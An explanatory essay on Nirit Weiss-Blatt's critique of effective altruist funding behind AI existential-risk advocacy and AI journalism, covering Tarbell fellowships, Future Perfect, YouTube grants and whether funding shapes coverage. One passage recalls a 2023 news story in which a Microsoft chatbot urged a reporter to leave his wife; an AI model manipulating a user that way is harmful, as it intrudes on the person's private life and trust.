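# Nirit Weiss-Blatt on effective altruist funding of AI journalism and the coverage of existential risk

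## What does Weiss-Blatt claim about the money behind AI coverage?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt is a communication researcher who studies how the press covers new technology. She was once a research fellow at the University of Southern California's Annenberg school of communication and journalism, according to her contributor page at the online magazine Freethink. She wrote *The Techlash and Tech Crisis Communication*, a book on the public backlash against large technology companies, contributes to the technology blog Techdirt, and publishes a newsletter called AI Panic. Since 2023 she has argued that a handful of rich donors built the movement that warns of human extinction from AI, that reporters seldom mention this, and that some of the same money pays for media about AI.

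### The movement and its donors

The warnings concern existential risk (x-risk), the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Weiss-Blatt traces them to two overlapping communities, the rationalists and the effective altruists. The rationalists, who want to improve human reasoning, gathered around blogs and an online forum called LessWrong. Their best-known writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. They became an organized movement in February 2012, when the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill and two colleagues launched the Centre for Effective Altruism. The public came to know the movement for charity such as providing bed nets against malaria, but many of its donors give priority to risks from AI.

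In *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, published in Techdirt in April 2024, Weiss-Blatt argues that the movement's leaders cared about AI from the start and recruited people with talk of global poverty. She draws on old forum posts and a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman. Some of the posts are awkward for the movement because they show that several prominent members clearly wanted to keep AI out of its public message. But MacAskill wrote in 2012 that existential risk dwarfs global poverty *if* one takes the arguments for it seriously, and her conclusion quotes him without that condition.

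Three donors recur in her work. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is the main funder, with his wife Cari Tuna, of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from advanced AI and makes its own grants. Sam Bankman-Fried gave through the FTX Future Fund until his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed; a jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023. She also mentions Elon Musk, whose $10 million launched FLI's work in 2015, but does not count him among the main three.

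### How the argument runs

Weiss-Blatt came to the subject through framing, the choice of which aspects of a subject a news story stresses, which shapes what readers take the story to be about. In early 2023, Weiss-Blatt (2023) sorted headlines about generative AI into ten frames, from the most enthusiastic to the most hostile, with little mention of money. That April, in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, she attributed the alarm about AI mostly to salesmanship. She argued that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was advertising his products by making them sound fearsome, and that campaigners such as Yudkowsky and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology had made careers out of fear. She mentioned donors only in an aside about Musk's share of FLI's budget.

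By December the donors had become central to Weiss-Blatt's argument. Her Techdirt review of the year, *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, begins with how quickly talk of extinction reached the front page. In March FLI published an open letter asking AI labs to pause their largest training runs for six months. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, followed with a statement that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and The New York Times reported it under a headline saying industry leaders warned of a "risk of extinction". TIME's cover in June read "The End of Humanity". Within months some of the most vocal people warning of extinction were speaking at the US Senate's AI forum and in the House of Lords.

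As the second step in her argument, Weiss-Blatt wrote that Open Philanthropy supplied over 90% of the Center for AI Safety's funds and Musk nearly 90% of FLI's. The Musk figure no longer looks accurate. It seems to rest on a 2021 budget of about €4 million, but she later reported that FLI received a cryptocurrency donation that year worth more than a hundred times as much.

Weiss-Blatt also complains that the press, and popular media generally, report warnings about AI without saying who funds the people making them. In *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) objected to a documentary that placed Harris midway between people alarmed about AI and people enthusiastic about it. His center had taken $500,000 from FLI, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people who worry about existential risk.

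In April 2023 Harris was telling audiences that half of over 700 leading researchers put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% or more, and opinion pieces in The New York Times and TIME repeated the claim. Weiss-Blatt checked the raw data from the survey behind the claim. Of 738 respondents, 149 had answered one question about extinction and 162 had answered another about extinction through human failure to control AI. As the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had pointed out, only 81 people gave 10% or higher. That is half of the 162 who answered the second question, so "half" looks right for those respondents, but "over 700" was misleading. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, received money from Open Philanthropy, Tallinn's circle and other effective altruist funds. Someone who knew all this would probably still be interested in the result but trust it less.

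Finally, she claims that the money also buys media directly. She lists Open Philanthropy grants of $7,533,224 to Kurzgesagt and $4,265,355 to Rational Animations, two YouTube channels that make animated explainers. The claim also covers money for newsrooms, mainly at Vox's Future Perfect section and through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism's fellowships, though many of the accusations against Tarbell come from other critics.

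### Half a billion, then 1.6 billion

In December 2023, Weiss-Blatt estimated that effective altruist funders had given about $500 million since 2014 to work on existential risk from AI. She compiled the figure from grantmakers' websites and public donation databases. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, with smaller amounts from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the FTX Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. She left out grants for more immediate problems such as jobs, privacy and disinformation.

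A year later, in *2024: AI Panic Flooded The Zone*, the total was $1.6 billion. Nobody tripled their giving in twelve months. What changed was mostly the counting. Her endnote gives two adjustments: she added $665 million that FLI had raised by selling a donation of Shiba Inu tokens, a joke cryptocurrency, and she raised Open Philanthropy's share from $735 million to about $780 million after seeing a newer chart of its grants. The missing piece is in one of her posts on X, which a public bookmark collection called *Test Information Space* preserves. There she says that two earlier summaries, of $500 million and $883 million, had both left FLI's windfall out. The endnote does not spell out the addition, but the parts fit:

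$883 million + $665 million + $45 million = $1,593 million

On that reading Open Philanthropy and FLI make up about nine-tenths of the total, and every other funder together accounts for roughly $150 million.

The sum is a fair guide to how much money this field has had, but a much weaker measure of what a few effective altruists spent on spreading alarm. It combines grants that Open Philanthropy paid or promised with money that FLI received, much of which FLI could still have been holding. The tokens came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, who is not one of her three donors; without his gift the total drops to about $930 million. Two of the three Open Philanthropy categories she adds up are "Global Catastrophic Risks" and "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". She treats these as other names for AI safety, but the labels are broad enough to include pandemics and nuclear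 war.

The $1.6 billion total also combines communication with technical research, scholarships, think tanks and conferences. The two YouTube grants come to $11.8 million, under 1% of the total. The real share for media must be higher, since she names only two recipients, but the total doesn't show how much higher.

### The Freethink essay

Weiss-Blatt's fullest statement about the press is *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, published by Freethink, which she describes as a small part of a forthcoming book. The piece is undated, but it cites a newsletter from January 2025 and is listed on a copy of Freethink's author page saved on 2 October 2025, so it came out between those dates.

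For a research project on AI coverage, Weiss-Blatt asked well-known AI journalists why stories about AI are so extreme. Matthew Hutson of The New Yorker said that people attend more to threats than to good news, and that AI, unlike earlier technologies, might act on its own. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, said that much of the purpose of news is to hold people to account, which praising a company doesn't do. Karen Hao, then at The Wall Street Journal, thought that the long-term worries grow out of real short-term ones. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica blamed a lifetime of science fiction, and Will Knight of WIRED stressed that nobody knows how the technology will turn out. Readership figures support Hutson's point about threats. A Guardian writer reported that his piece on worst-case scenarios drew five times as many readers as the one on best cases.

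None of the journalists Weiss-Blatt quotes mentions donors; she raises the subject herself in the second half of the piece. She writes that when she looked for coverage of the rationalists and effective altruists, she "found little in-depth reporting", and that Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried "were rarely mentioned". This lack of coverage is the blind spot in her title. She grants that it is partly innocent, because both movements are full of jargon and hard to explain to a general reader. She also says that some leading AI journalists, including her interviewees, do write about these people, and she wants more such reporting.

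Weiss-Blatt's proposal is milder than her rhetoric. Whenever a story raises fears of out-of-control AI, she wants the reporter to find out who is giving the warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for the work. If FLI lobbies in Washington for strict rules, for example, the story should mention that it received over half a billion dollars in 2021. She asks reporters to place the warnings "within the networks that produce them", not to denounce anyone.

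This rule of reporting is hard to object to, since readers expect to hear when an oil company has paid for a climate study. But she applies it unevenly, invoking it when a story evokes fear and not when a company with shares to sell promises a cure for cancer. She argues that those who foresee doom try to stop other people's work while the optimists merely build, but this assumes the answer to the question in dispute. Knowing who paid for a warning also doesn't settle whether it is true. She does ask, separately, for sources who bring evidence, yet in the same essay she writes of the extinction scenarios that "the validity of the claims hardly matters" any more, because the shared story has taken over.

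### Three claims in one

Her readers, friendly and hostile, tend to run together three claims that need different evidence:

- **Omission:** news stories pass on warnings of extinction without telling readers who funds the people giving them.
- **Influence:** the money changes what journalists and other media makers produce.
- **Causation:** the money explains why extinction became such a common way to frame AI in the news.

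Weiss-Blatt asserts omission outright. It is the thesis of the Freethink essay.

Weiss-Blatt mostly leaves readers to judge whether the money influences coverage. In these texts, she never shows a donor altering a reporter's story. Her closest example is a remark from Rational Animations that it had discussed with Open Philanthropy how a video works better if viewers can easily fall into an "intellectual rabbit hole" afterwards. The remark shows a grantee and its funder discussing how to persuade people, but the grantee is an animation studio rather than a news organization.

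Weiss-Blatt is least clear about whether the money caused the coverage. She says explicitly that the three donors are "responsible for the proliferation of hundreds of organizations" and that a subculture gained its power through half a billion dollars. But she mostly just places the funding and the headlines side by side. In the 2023 review, she describes the funding and then says in the closing section that x-risk with effective altruist backing "took over" AI media coverage, so a reader naturally connects the two. In the first half of the Freethink essay, though, she explains why frightening stories would sell even without donors.

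Others have been less careful in linking the money to the coverage. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising President Trump, cited her research in arguing that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI, as Fortune (2025) reported. His claim is fully causal and covers public opinion as well as the news.

### Did the press leave the donors out?

By 2025, Weiss-Blatt's phrase "little in-depth reporting" was already an overstatement, at least for politics. In October 2023, in the year she complained about most, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) reprinted a passage describing a "sprawling web" of influence and tens of millions of dollars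 for think tanks such as RAND. A second Politico article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, reported that more than half a dozen sceptical researchers thought hundreds of millions of effective altruist dollars were skewing how policymakers talked about AI safety. Weiss-Blatt knew of such work, since her 2023 review refers readers to reporting on the movement's part in the AI policies of Joe Biden and of Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister.

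Since then, news outlets have begun to cover the donors themselves. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* covered the funding of journalism in December 2025. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy tech donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, in an article about campaigners who now sponsor YouTube creators. One such group, ControlAI, had drawn just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026, and 1.6 million for a single paid collaboration.

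The autumn of 2026 brought a cluster. In early September, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic after a resignation post by an Anthropic researcher, which rather undercuts the Freethink essay's view that the mood had shifted from threat to opportunity. Articles about the money and the movement came out alongside the alarm. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that a nonprofit which had investigated a security breach involving OpenAI's agents runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and tied a further $40 billion a year of such funding to two stock-market listings. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, covered the administration's attacks on the movement, and Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, followed the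 money into that year's elections. A column at a left-leaning news site even carried Weiss-Blatt's first question as its title: Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*

These articles show that the press does not ignore the donors. But I suspect Weiss-Blatt's claim is closer to a narrower one, which the articles don't refute, that ordinary news stories quoting the Center for AI Safety or FLI don't name those groups' funders. Someone who reads only the wire report about an open letter won't see an investigation on Politico's site. Settling the narrower claim would require taking a sample of stories that quote these groups and counting how many name a funder, ideally with a matching count for stories that quote people paid by AI companies. Weiss-Blatt offers examples and her impression as a long-time reader of the coverage, but no such count.

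## Which AI journalism has effective altruist money paid for?

Most of the effective altruist money for AI journalism has gone through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that pays for reporting through newsroom fellowships and grants. Tarbell received about $26 million between 2022 and 2026, nearly all of it from donors Weiss-Blatt has spent years writing about. Critics often mention Future Perfect, a section of Vox, alongside Tarbell, but much less effective altruist funding is documented there. Effective altruist donors have also paid YouTube channels and campaign groups, and Weiss-Blatt's own work mostly documents those payments.

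Weiss-Blatt has written surprisingly little about the newsrooms. She names neither Tarbell nor Vox in her Techdirt articles from May 2022 to April 2026. In her Freethink essay, she complains that reporters ignore the donors but doesn't mention that the same donors pay some reporters' salaries.

### Future Perfect

Vox launched Future Perfect in 2018 to cover important problems from an openly effective altruist viewpoint. Its first outside funding came from the Rockefeller Foundation, which isn't part of the movement, so Vox's editors seem to have chosen the viewpoint themselves rather than adopted it in return for effective altruist money.

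In August 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried's family foundation, Building a Stronger Future, awarded Future Perfect a grant for a reporting project planned for 2023. FTX collapsed that November, and Vox put the project on hold. Vox disclosed the grant in its coverage of the collapse, including the article in which Future Perfect's Kelsey Piper published private messages from Bankman-Fried that made him look considerably worse.

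Vox has since disclosed that Future Perfect is partly funded by the BEMC Foundation, whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic. It also discloses that its parent company, Vox Media, has a partnership agreement with OpenAI. These notes give no amounts, so they don't let readers work out what share of the section's budget came from effective altruists. They do show that the financial interests are mixed. An early investor in Anthropic gains when an AI company does well, which is not the motive that critics of "doomer" money have in mind.

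Weiss-Blatt uses Future Perfect only as a source. In Freethink she quotes Piper, speaking on the podcast *Good Robot*, about how rationalists in the Bay Area and Oxford persuaded effective altruists to take AI seriously. She introduces her as "Vox's Kelsey Piper" and doesn't mention Future Perfect's viewpoint. Weiss-Blatt's rule about disclosing funders doesn't strictly apply, because Piper was describing the movement, not warning about AI. Readers would probably still want to know that Piper wrote for a section with effective altruist sympathies.

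### How a Tarbell fellowship works

Tarbell is named after Ida Tarbell, the reporter who exposed the business methods of John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil. It started in 2022, and its early interests were wider than AI. In an appeal on Manifund, a fundraising website for AI safety and effective altruist projects, Tarbell reported choosing five full-time fellows for 2023 from more than 950 candidates. It placed three at TIME and one at Coda, and helped the fifth to freelance for The New Yorker. One fellow expected to cover global development, another nuclear policy and national security, and another risks from AI. A fourth was writing about intimate partner violence. Apart from that last subject, these are largely effective altruist causes.

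The program then narrowed its focus to AI and grew to seven fellows in 2024 and sixteen in 2025. *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, a recruiting notice, names The Guardian, Bloomberg, TIME and NBC News among the previous year's hosts. Tarbell now lists more than two dozen partner newsrooms, including NPR, USA Today, CNBC, Scientific American, TechCrunch and Fortune.

The Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page describes the 2027–28 program. Applicants complete a work test and an interview with Tarbell, then interview with newsrooms. Fellows spend the summer on a full-time remote course in AI and journalism, with guest lectures and graded assignments, then attend a week-long summit together. From September to May they work as reporters in a newsroom, with a possible second year.

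The newsroom therefore gets a full-time AI reporter for nine months, with most or all of the salary paid from outside. It has a say in which reporter it takes, but Tarbell selects the candidates and trains them. An outside funder could influence coverage by deciding who gets to be an AI reporter, without ever seeing a draft, though the funding alone doesn't show that this happens.

The pay has risen quickly:

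| Intake | Fellows | Senior fellows |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | up to $50,000 | not stated |
| 2026 | $60,000–$80,000 | $90,000–$110,000 |
| 2027 | $75,000–$120,000 | $115,000–$135,000 |

The first row comes from *Tarbell Fellowship 2025*, and the second from Mediabistro's *Tarbell AI Journalism Fellowship*, a job advertisement that seems to be for the 2026 intake. The top rate for an ordinary fellow has more than doubled in two years. I suspect better pay makes the fellows a less ideological group, since a $50,000 job in San Francisco or London would mostly attract people who already cared a lot about AI. It also makes it harder for a host newsroom to replace its free reporter out of its own budget.

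Two of Weiss-Blatt's remarks bear on Tarbell, though she doesn't name it. In December 2024 she wrote that TIME had had a "full-blown love affair with AI doomers" and that it was continuing. TIME took three of Tarbell's first five fellows and has gone on hosting them. She needs links like this to support her argument, but she doesn't mention this one, and it would be weak evidence on its own. Her main example from TIME is an outside opinion piece, Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay calling for air strikes on rogue data centers.

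In December 2025 Weiss-Blatt wrote about a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI who had abandoned non-violence. She contrasted his penniless group with the organizations that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn fund. In an endnote, she referred readers to the newsletter Transformer for a guide to telling the activist groups apart. *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in Civic Tech Field Guide's directory of public-interest technology projects, lists Transformer as a Tarbell project. It is a little awkward for her that she relied on journalism from an organization that Moskovitz and Tallinn fund without telling readers who funds it, though she presumably cited the guide because it was accurate.

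### Who pays Tarbell

The most detailed account of Tarbell's income is Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a public database of AI safety grants. It records 17 grants from 11 funders:

| Funder | Amount, 2022–26 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $23,100,930 | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $2,110,000 | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,334 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | 1% |
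| Seven small donors | $39,193 | under 1% |
| **Total** | **$25,993,457** | |

Coefficient Giving and Tallinn together account for 97% of Tarbell's funding, so critics who describe it as a project of effective altruist donors are right about where its money comes from. Tallinn's latest gift, $807,000 for general support, came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in September 2026.

The total is slightly too high because the database still counts $28,650 that Tarbell says it has returned. Six of the small gifts add up to exactly that amount. Tarbell announced on its Manifund fundraising page, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, on 24 September 2026 that it had returned everything it raised there because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who used to run Bankman-Fried's trading firm.

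The total may also be too low, and by a larger amount, because Civic Tech Field Guide lists seven funders that the database lacks, without giving amounts. They include ACX Grants, which the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander runs, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation. Together, the seven would need to have given about $2.9 million to bring Coefficient Giving's share below 80%, which seems unlikely for a group that includes two private individuals.

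Tarbell has tried to find other money, with little success. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match public donations up to $200,000, so even the attempt to broaden its funding relied on Tallinn's circle. Some sympathetic donors didn't see the point. In an October 2025 review reproduced in the Manifund database, the donor Marcus Abramovitch wrote that he disliked "trying very hard for non-OP dollars", meaning money from anyone but Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). His objection makes sense if all that matters is getting AI reporters hired, but a nonprofit that wants newsrooms and readers to believe it is independent has good reason to want a second large funder.

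In another review, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, recommended a $10,000 grant to Tarbell in September 2025. He said that Tarbell journalists had interviewed him several times, and that they had read the research, asked critical questions and made fewer factual errors than most reporters. By calling their work "better", he added, he didn't mean that they shared his opinions. This is useful testimony about their competence, but it also means that one of their sources was recommending money for them, though the sum was tiny and Tarbell later returned it along with other money.

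### The $10 million fund

Until recently Tarbell's grants, excluding fellowships, were small. They ranged from $1,000 to $20,000 and totaled about $400,000 over four years, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*. In October 2026 Tarbell announced that it would give newsrooms and other media projects at least $10 million by the end of 2027, about 25 times the earlier total in a little over a year. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, broke the news for Semafor and described Tarbell as "close to the AI safety movement". Most of the new grants will be between $50,000 and $500,000, and a few could reach several million.

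The first two grants both involve NPR. Its Power and Influence team receives $250,000 for reporting on how AI interacts with politics and money, and $480,000 goes to *Machine Gods*, a twice-weekly video show that Kevin Roose and Casey Newton make in partnership with NPR. Together these grants are about 7% of the fund. Roush (2026) reported in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* that applications for the current round close on 11 December 2026. It is therefore too early to tell what kind of journalism most of the money will pay for.

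Roose already appears in Weiss-Blatt's history of the AI panic. He wrote the February 2023 New York Times story about a Microsoft chatbot that urged him to leave his wife, and in her review of that year she calls its publication "a turning point". One of Tarbell's first big grants has thus gone to the reporter with whose story, in her telling, the frightening headlines took off. But the grant can't have influenced the story, which came out more than three and a half years earlier. Newton had worked with Tarbell before the grant, through his newsletter, Platformer.

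Extinction isn't among the fund's stated priorities. Roush lists accountability reporting on the leading AI companies, lobbying and campaign finance, AI policy, incidents, explainers, jobs, developments in China and AI's "transformative potential". Most editors would list much the same topics. One item may be tilted. Abu-Fadel says the political reporting is meant to examine how AI companies and groups aligned with them influence American politics, but AI safety donors, who also fund Tarbell, spend money on elections too. A grant to investigate those donors would be good evidence of the fund's independence, and the announcement doesn't rule one out.

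AI companies also pay for journalism. OpenAI has supported the American Journalism Project, which funds local news, and has supported AI fellowships at the Lenfest Institute. If readers should hear about Coefficient Giving's money, they should hear about OpenAI's too.

### Video channels and campaigners

Nearly all of Weiss-Blatt's own evidence about paid media is about media other than news outlets. In December 2024 she wrote that YouTube was "flooded with prophecies of AI doom", some of them aimed at children. She described Kurzgesagt and Rational Animations, the two channels with Open Philanthropy grants, as "tailored for kids". Bankman-Fried had planned to give Rational Animations another $400,000 before his fraud came to light.

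Rational Animations exists largely to explain ideas from the rationalist and effective altruist communities, above all AI risk. Kurzgesagt makes cartoons for a general audience about black holes, the immune system and many other subjects, so its $7.5 million can't all be counted as spending on AI, let alone on extinction risk. Both channels are better described as educational video than as journalism, because their makers choose a subject and explain it as persuasively as they can, and aren't expected to seek comment from the other side. Viewers, especially children, still have reason to want the funder named on screen.

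Tarbell has now received more than twice as much as these two channels combined. Weiss-Blatt's published examples therefore leave out the largest recipient, which is also the one most relevant to her complaint about the press.

The Center for Humane Technology is even less like a newsroom. It campaigns on the effects of technology, and its $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute paid for ordinary advocacy. Weiss-Blatt connects the center to the media through the 2026 documentary *The AI Doc*. In a footnote, she cites the producers' account that the center's co-founder, Tristan Harris, approached them after ChatGPT came out, and that they decided to make a film about AI after watching his talk *The AI Dilemma*. She doesn't claim that the institute paid for the film. If the producers' account is right, a funded campaigner persuaded filmmakers to cover his subject, as campaigners of every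 kind try to do.

Campaign groups have also started to sponsor other people's videos. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that ControlAI sponsored an episode of the popular science show SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, said there is a "massive awareness gap with the public" and that people now get much of their information from creators. ControlAI's sponsorships don't belong in a total of effective altruist grantmakers' spending on journalism, because they are advertising and ControlAI is a campaign group, not one of those grantmakers. The Frame Fellowship, which supports online creators who make content about AI safety, is harder to classify because it takes the form of a journalism fellowship but defines its subject by a cause.

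Weiss-Blatt's attention has shifted the same way. According to Reletter's *AI PANIC*, a listing of her newsletter's issues, she published "What 10 Studies Reveal About AI Panic in the Media" in about May 2026. The first half covers academic research on AI coverage, and the second covers organized activity among creators and influencers, which she thinks the researchers miss.

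## Does the funding change what reporters write?

Effective altruist money clearly pays for more reporting about AI, but it is much harder to tell whether the money changes what reporters write. Two news outlets looked into the Tarbell fellowship in late 2025, one with obvious hostility, and neither found a funder telling a fellow what to write.

A funder can affect the news without giving orders. A program can pick reporters who already share its worries. A subsidy can produce more stories on one subject, whatever the stories conclude. Reporters can go easy on someone whose money they hope to get later. Tarbell relies on an editorial firewall, a rule that those who pay for journalism have no say in what is covered or how. The firewall blocks direct orders but does little about these three kinds of influence.

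### The NBC News story

In October 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. The nonprofits said the demands were overly broad and seemed meant to intimidate them. OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk and suggested that the nonprofits were somehow connected to him.

On 7 December, Semafor broke the news that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), one of the groups in the story, helps to fund Tarbell. After the complaint, NBC quietly added a disclosure. According to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, the disclosure stated that Tarbell pays the fellow's salary and that FLI partly funds Tarbell.

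Semafor's article gives two dates for the NBC story, "last month" in its opening line and October further down. October is correct. *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025), a San Francisco Foundation notice, includes an extract from the story under the date 15 October.

OpenAI had a point about the disclosure. FLI provides only about 1% of Tarbell's recorded income, and many readers would not mind that, but they have to be told about it to judge for themselves. The link is also closer than that share suggests, because FLI's co-founder Jaan Tallinn has given Tarbell 14 times as much as FLI has. The note, as the Examiner describes it, mentions only FLI.

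None of this makes the story wrong. Semafor reported no complaint from OpenAI about the facts, and other outlets confirmed that the subpoenas existed. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 14 October 2025) reported that OpenAI had served two subpoenas on Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety nonprofit Encode, one addressed to Encode and one to him personally. The San Francisco Standard also covered subpoenas to OpenAI's critics, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits*. Futurism reported that Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group The Midas Project, later said OpenAI had asked the group to identify every former employee, congressional office and potential investor it had spoken to.

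It is unclear what OpenAI wanted the subpoenas to achieve. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, described them as routine fact-finding in the Musk case. That could be true for FLI, since Musk was an early donor. But Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, publicly warned the company against tactics "that make us into a frightening power instead of a virtuous one", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, even though he thought Musk was trying to harm OpenAI. Readers who distrust the NBC story because of Tarbell's funding still have to account for this criticism from inside the company.

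The public would have heard about the subpoenas without Tarbell's money, since several outlets covered them around the same time. NBC seems mainly to have added the count of seven groups.

### Who directs the fellows

Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, told Semafor that "Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's communications director and a former executive editor of TIME, said the grantmaker has no part in coverage decisions. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media, which owns The Verge, said the newsrooms' own editors guide the fellows, though none would discuss it on the record.

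All of these people would be expected to say so. The Examiner provides better evidence, because it set out to show that donors were shaping coverage but described no case of interference. It also acknowledged that fellows' stories go through the same fact-checking as everyone else's.

Tarbell's rule is also standard. Under principles published by the American Press Institute, newsrooms should never let funders review a story before publication or dictate its conclusions. Report for America, which also places reporters in newsrooms, leaves every publishing decision to the host newsroom, according to Report Local's *Funding Guidelines*. The Institute for Nonprofit News's standards, which Mountain State Spotlight adopts in its *Editorial Independence Policy*, even allow newsrooms to take money for coverage of a particular topic.

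In its principles, the American Press Institute advises newsrooms to have a review process for money tied to a beat, especially if the funder has an interest in related policy. This advice fits Tarbell closely, since Coefficient Giving and FLI both fund work on AI policy. The host newsrooms wouldn't discuss their arrangements openly, so outsiders can't tell whether they held such a review.

Tarbell has more say over subjects when it awards grants for particular stories. In January 2026, it asked for reporting that holds leading AI companies accountable, tracks who influences AI policy, or investigates how governments and militaries use AI (call reproduced in Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center accepting AI fellowship applications*). The new $10 million fund likewise leaves editorial decisions to the newsrooms but comes with a list of priorities, which applicants can use to decide what to propose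 without being told.

Funders can affect coverage through the topics they support. The Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that funds journalism, runs its own AI program, the *AI Accountability Network*, which lists 35 fellows reporting from 29 countries over four cohorts. They have covered the environmental effects of data centers, gig workers who unknowingly train AI for repressive uses, and governments' use of AI in welfare systems. Even if funders had no say in the reporting at either this program or the one funded by effective altruists, the two could still leave readers with quite different ideas of what is wrong with AI.

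### Who gets chosen

Critics' best evidence is Tarbell's early recruiting. Its first call for applicants, *Applications for the 2023 Tarbell Fellowship now open*, sought journalists "intent on improving the world" and gave global poverty and existential risks as its examples of important topics.

In September 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended $999,000 for Training for Good, the organization then running the fellowship. The grant note, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good*, lists the money under "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". This is an odd description of training for reporters, and it suggests the funder expected at least some fellows to belong to this community or join it.

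The same month, Crosson, posting as Cillian_ (2023), advertised the 2024 fellowship on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Tarbell Fellowship 2024*. Crosson wrote that people who want to reduce risks from advanced AI were neglecting journalism as a career, and that fellows could focus public debate on the most important risks, "drive engagement with specific policy proposals" and hold the big AI labs to account. Crosson also asked for open-minded people who wanted the truth of a story even when it conflicted with their beliefs. A good reporter could pursue those goals and stay open-minded, but someone who takes up journalism to reduce AI risk has a view about what the news should accomplish before reporting anything.

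By 2025 the pitch had changed. An employee posting as sawyer (2025) wrote in *Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell* that Tarbell isn't an advocacy organization, wants journalists with a variety of perspectives, and often funds reporting its staff disagree with. Sawyer advised anyone who gets frustrated by enforced neutrality not to apply for a job there.

These were one employee's opinions about working at Tarbell, whereas Crosson's post was the official advertisement for fellows. Sawyer also assumed that readers already accepted that AI could very possibly cause human extinction. So Tarbell was by then willing to support reporters who didn't share its staff's concerns, but it was still looking for staff among people who did. One of the jobs on offer was to build a community of journalists who would "shape how the world understands transformative AI".

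Tarbell now says it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", as quoted in the Examiner. "Understanding of AI" is a less neutral criterion than it looks, because people who work on AI disagree about whether understanding the technology means taking extinction seriously. An interviewer who thinks it does could reject a skeptic as badly informed without noticing any bias.

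Tarbell can also be very selective. Its 2025 job advertisement mentions vetting more than 2,000 applications, and a class of sixteen, like that year's, would take fewer than one in a hundred. Even a mild preference for applicants worried about AI could fill a class with them. No published data on fellows' opinions show whether Tarbell has such a preference. Surveying each new class about AI risk before training starts, and asking AI reporters elsewhere the same questions, would go a long way toward settling this.

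### More stories about AI

The subsidy is the only effect Tarbell openly wants. On its Manifund page, it sets a goal of supporting 10,000 high-quality stories about AI at major outlets by 2030. A fellow who published two AI stories a week for nine months would write nearly 80, so a class of sixteen would write about 1,250 a year. Tarbell would need eight such classes, or bigger classes and many more grants, to reach its goal.

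A free reporter matters more when a newsroom is shrinking. The Washington Examiner pointed out that NBC News announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after its Tarbell fellow started. An editor who gets a free AI reporter while cutting other staff will have proportionally more AI coverage, even if the editor treats the fellow like anyone else. Some of this coverage would have existed anyway, because AI was already one of the biggest stories.

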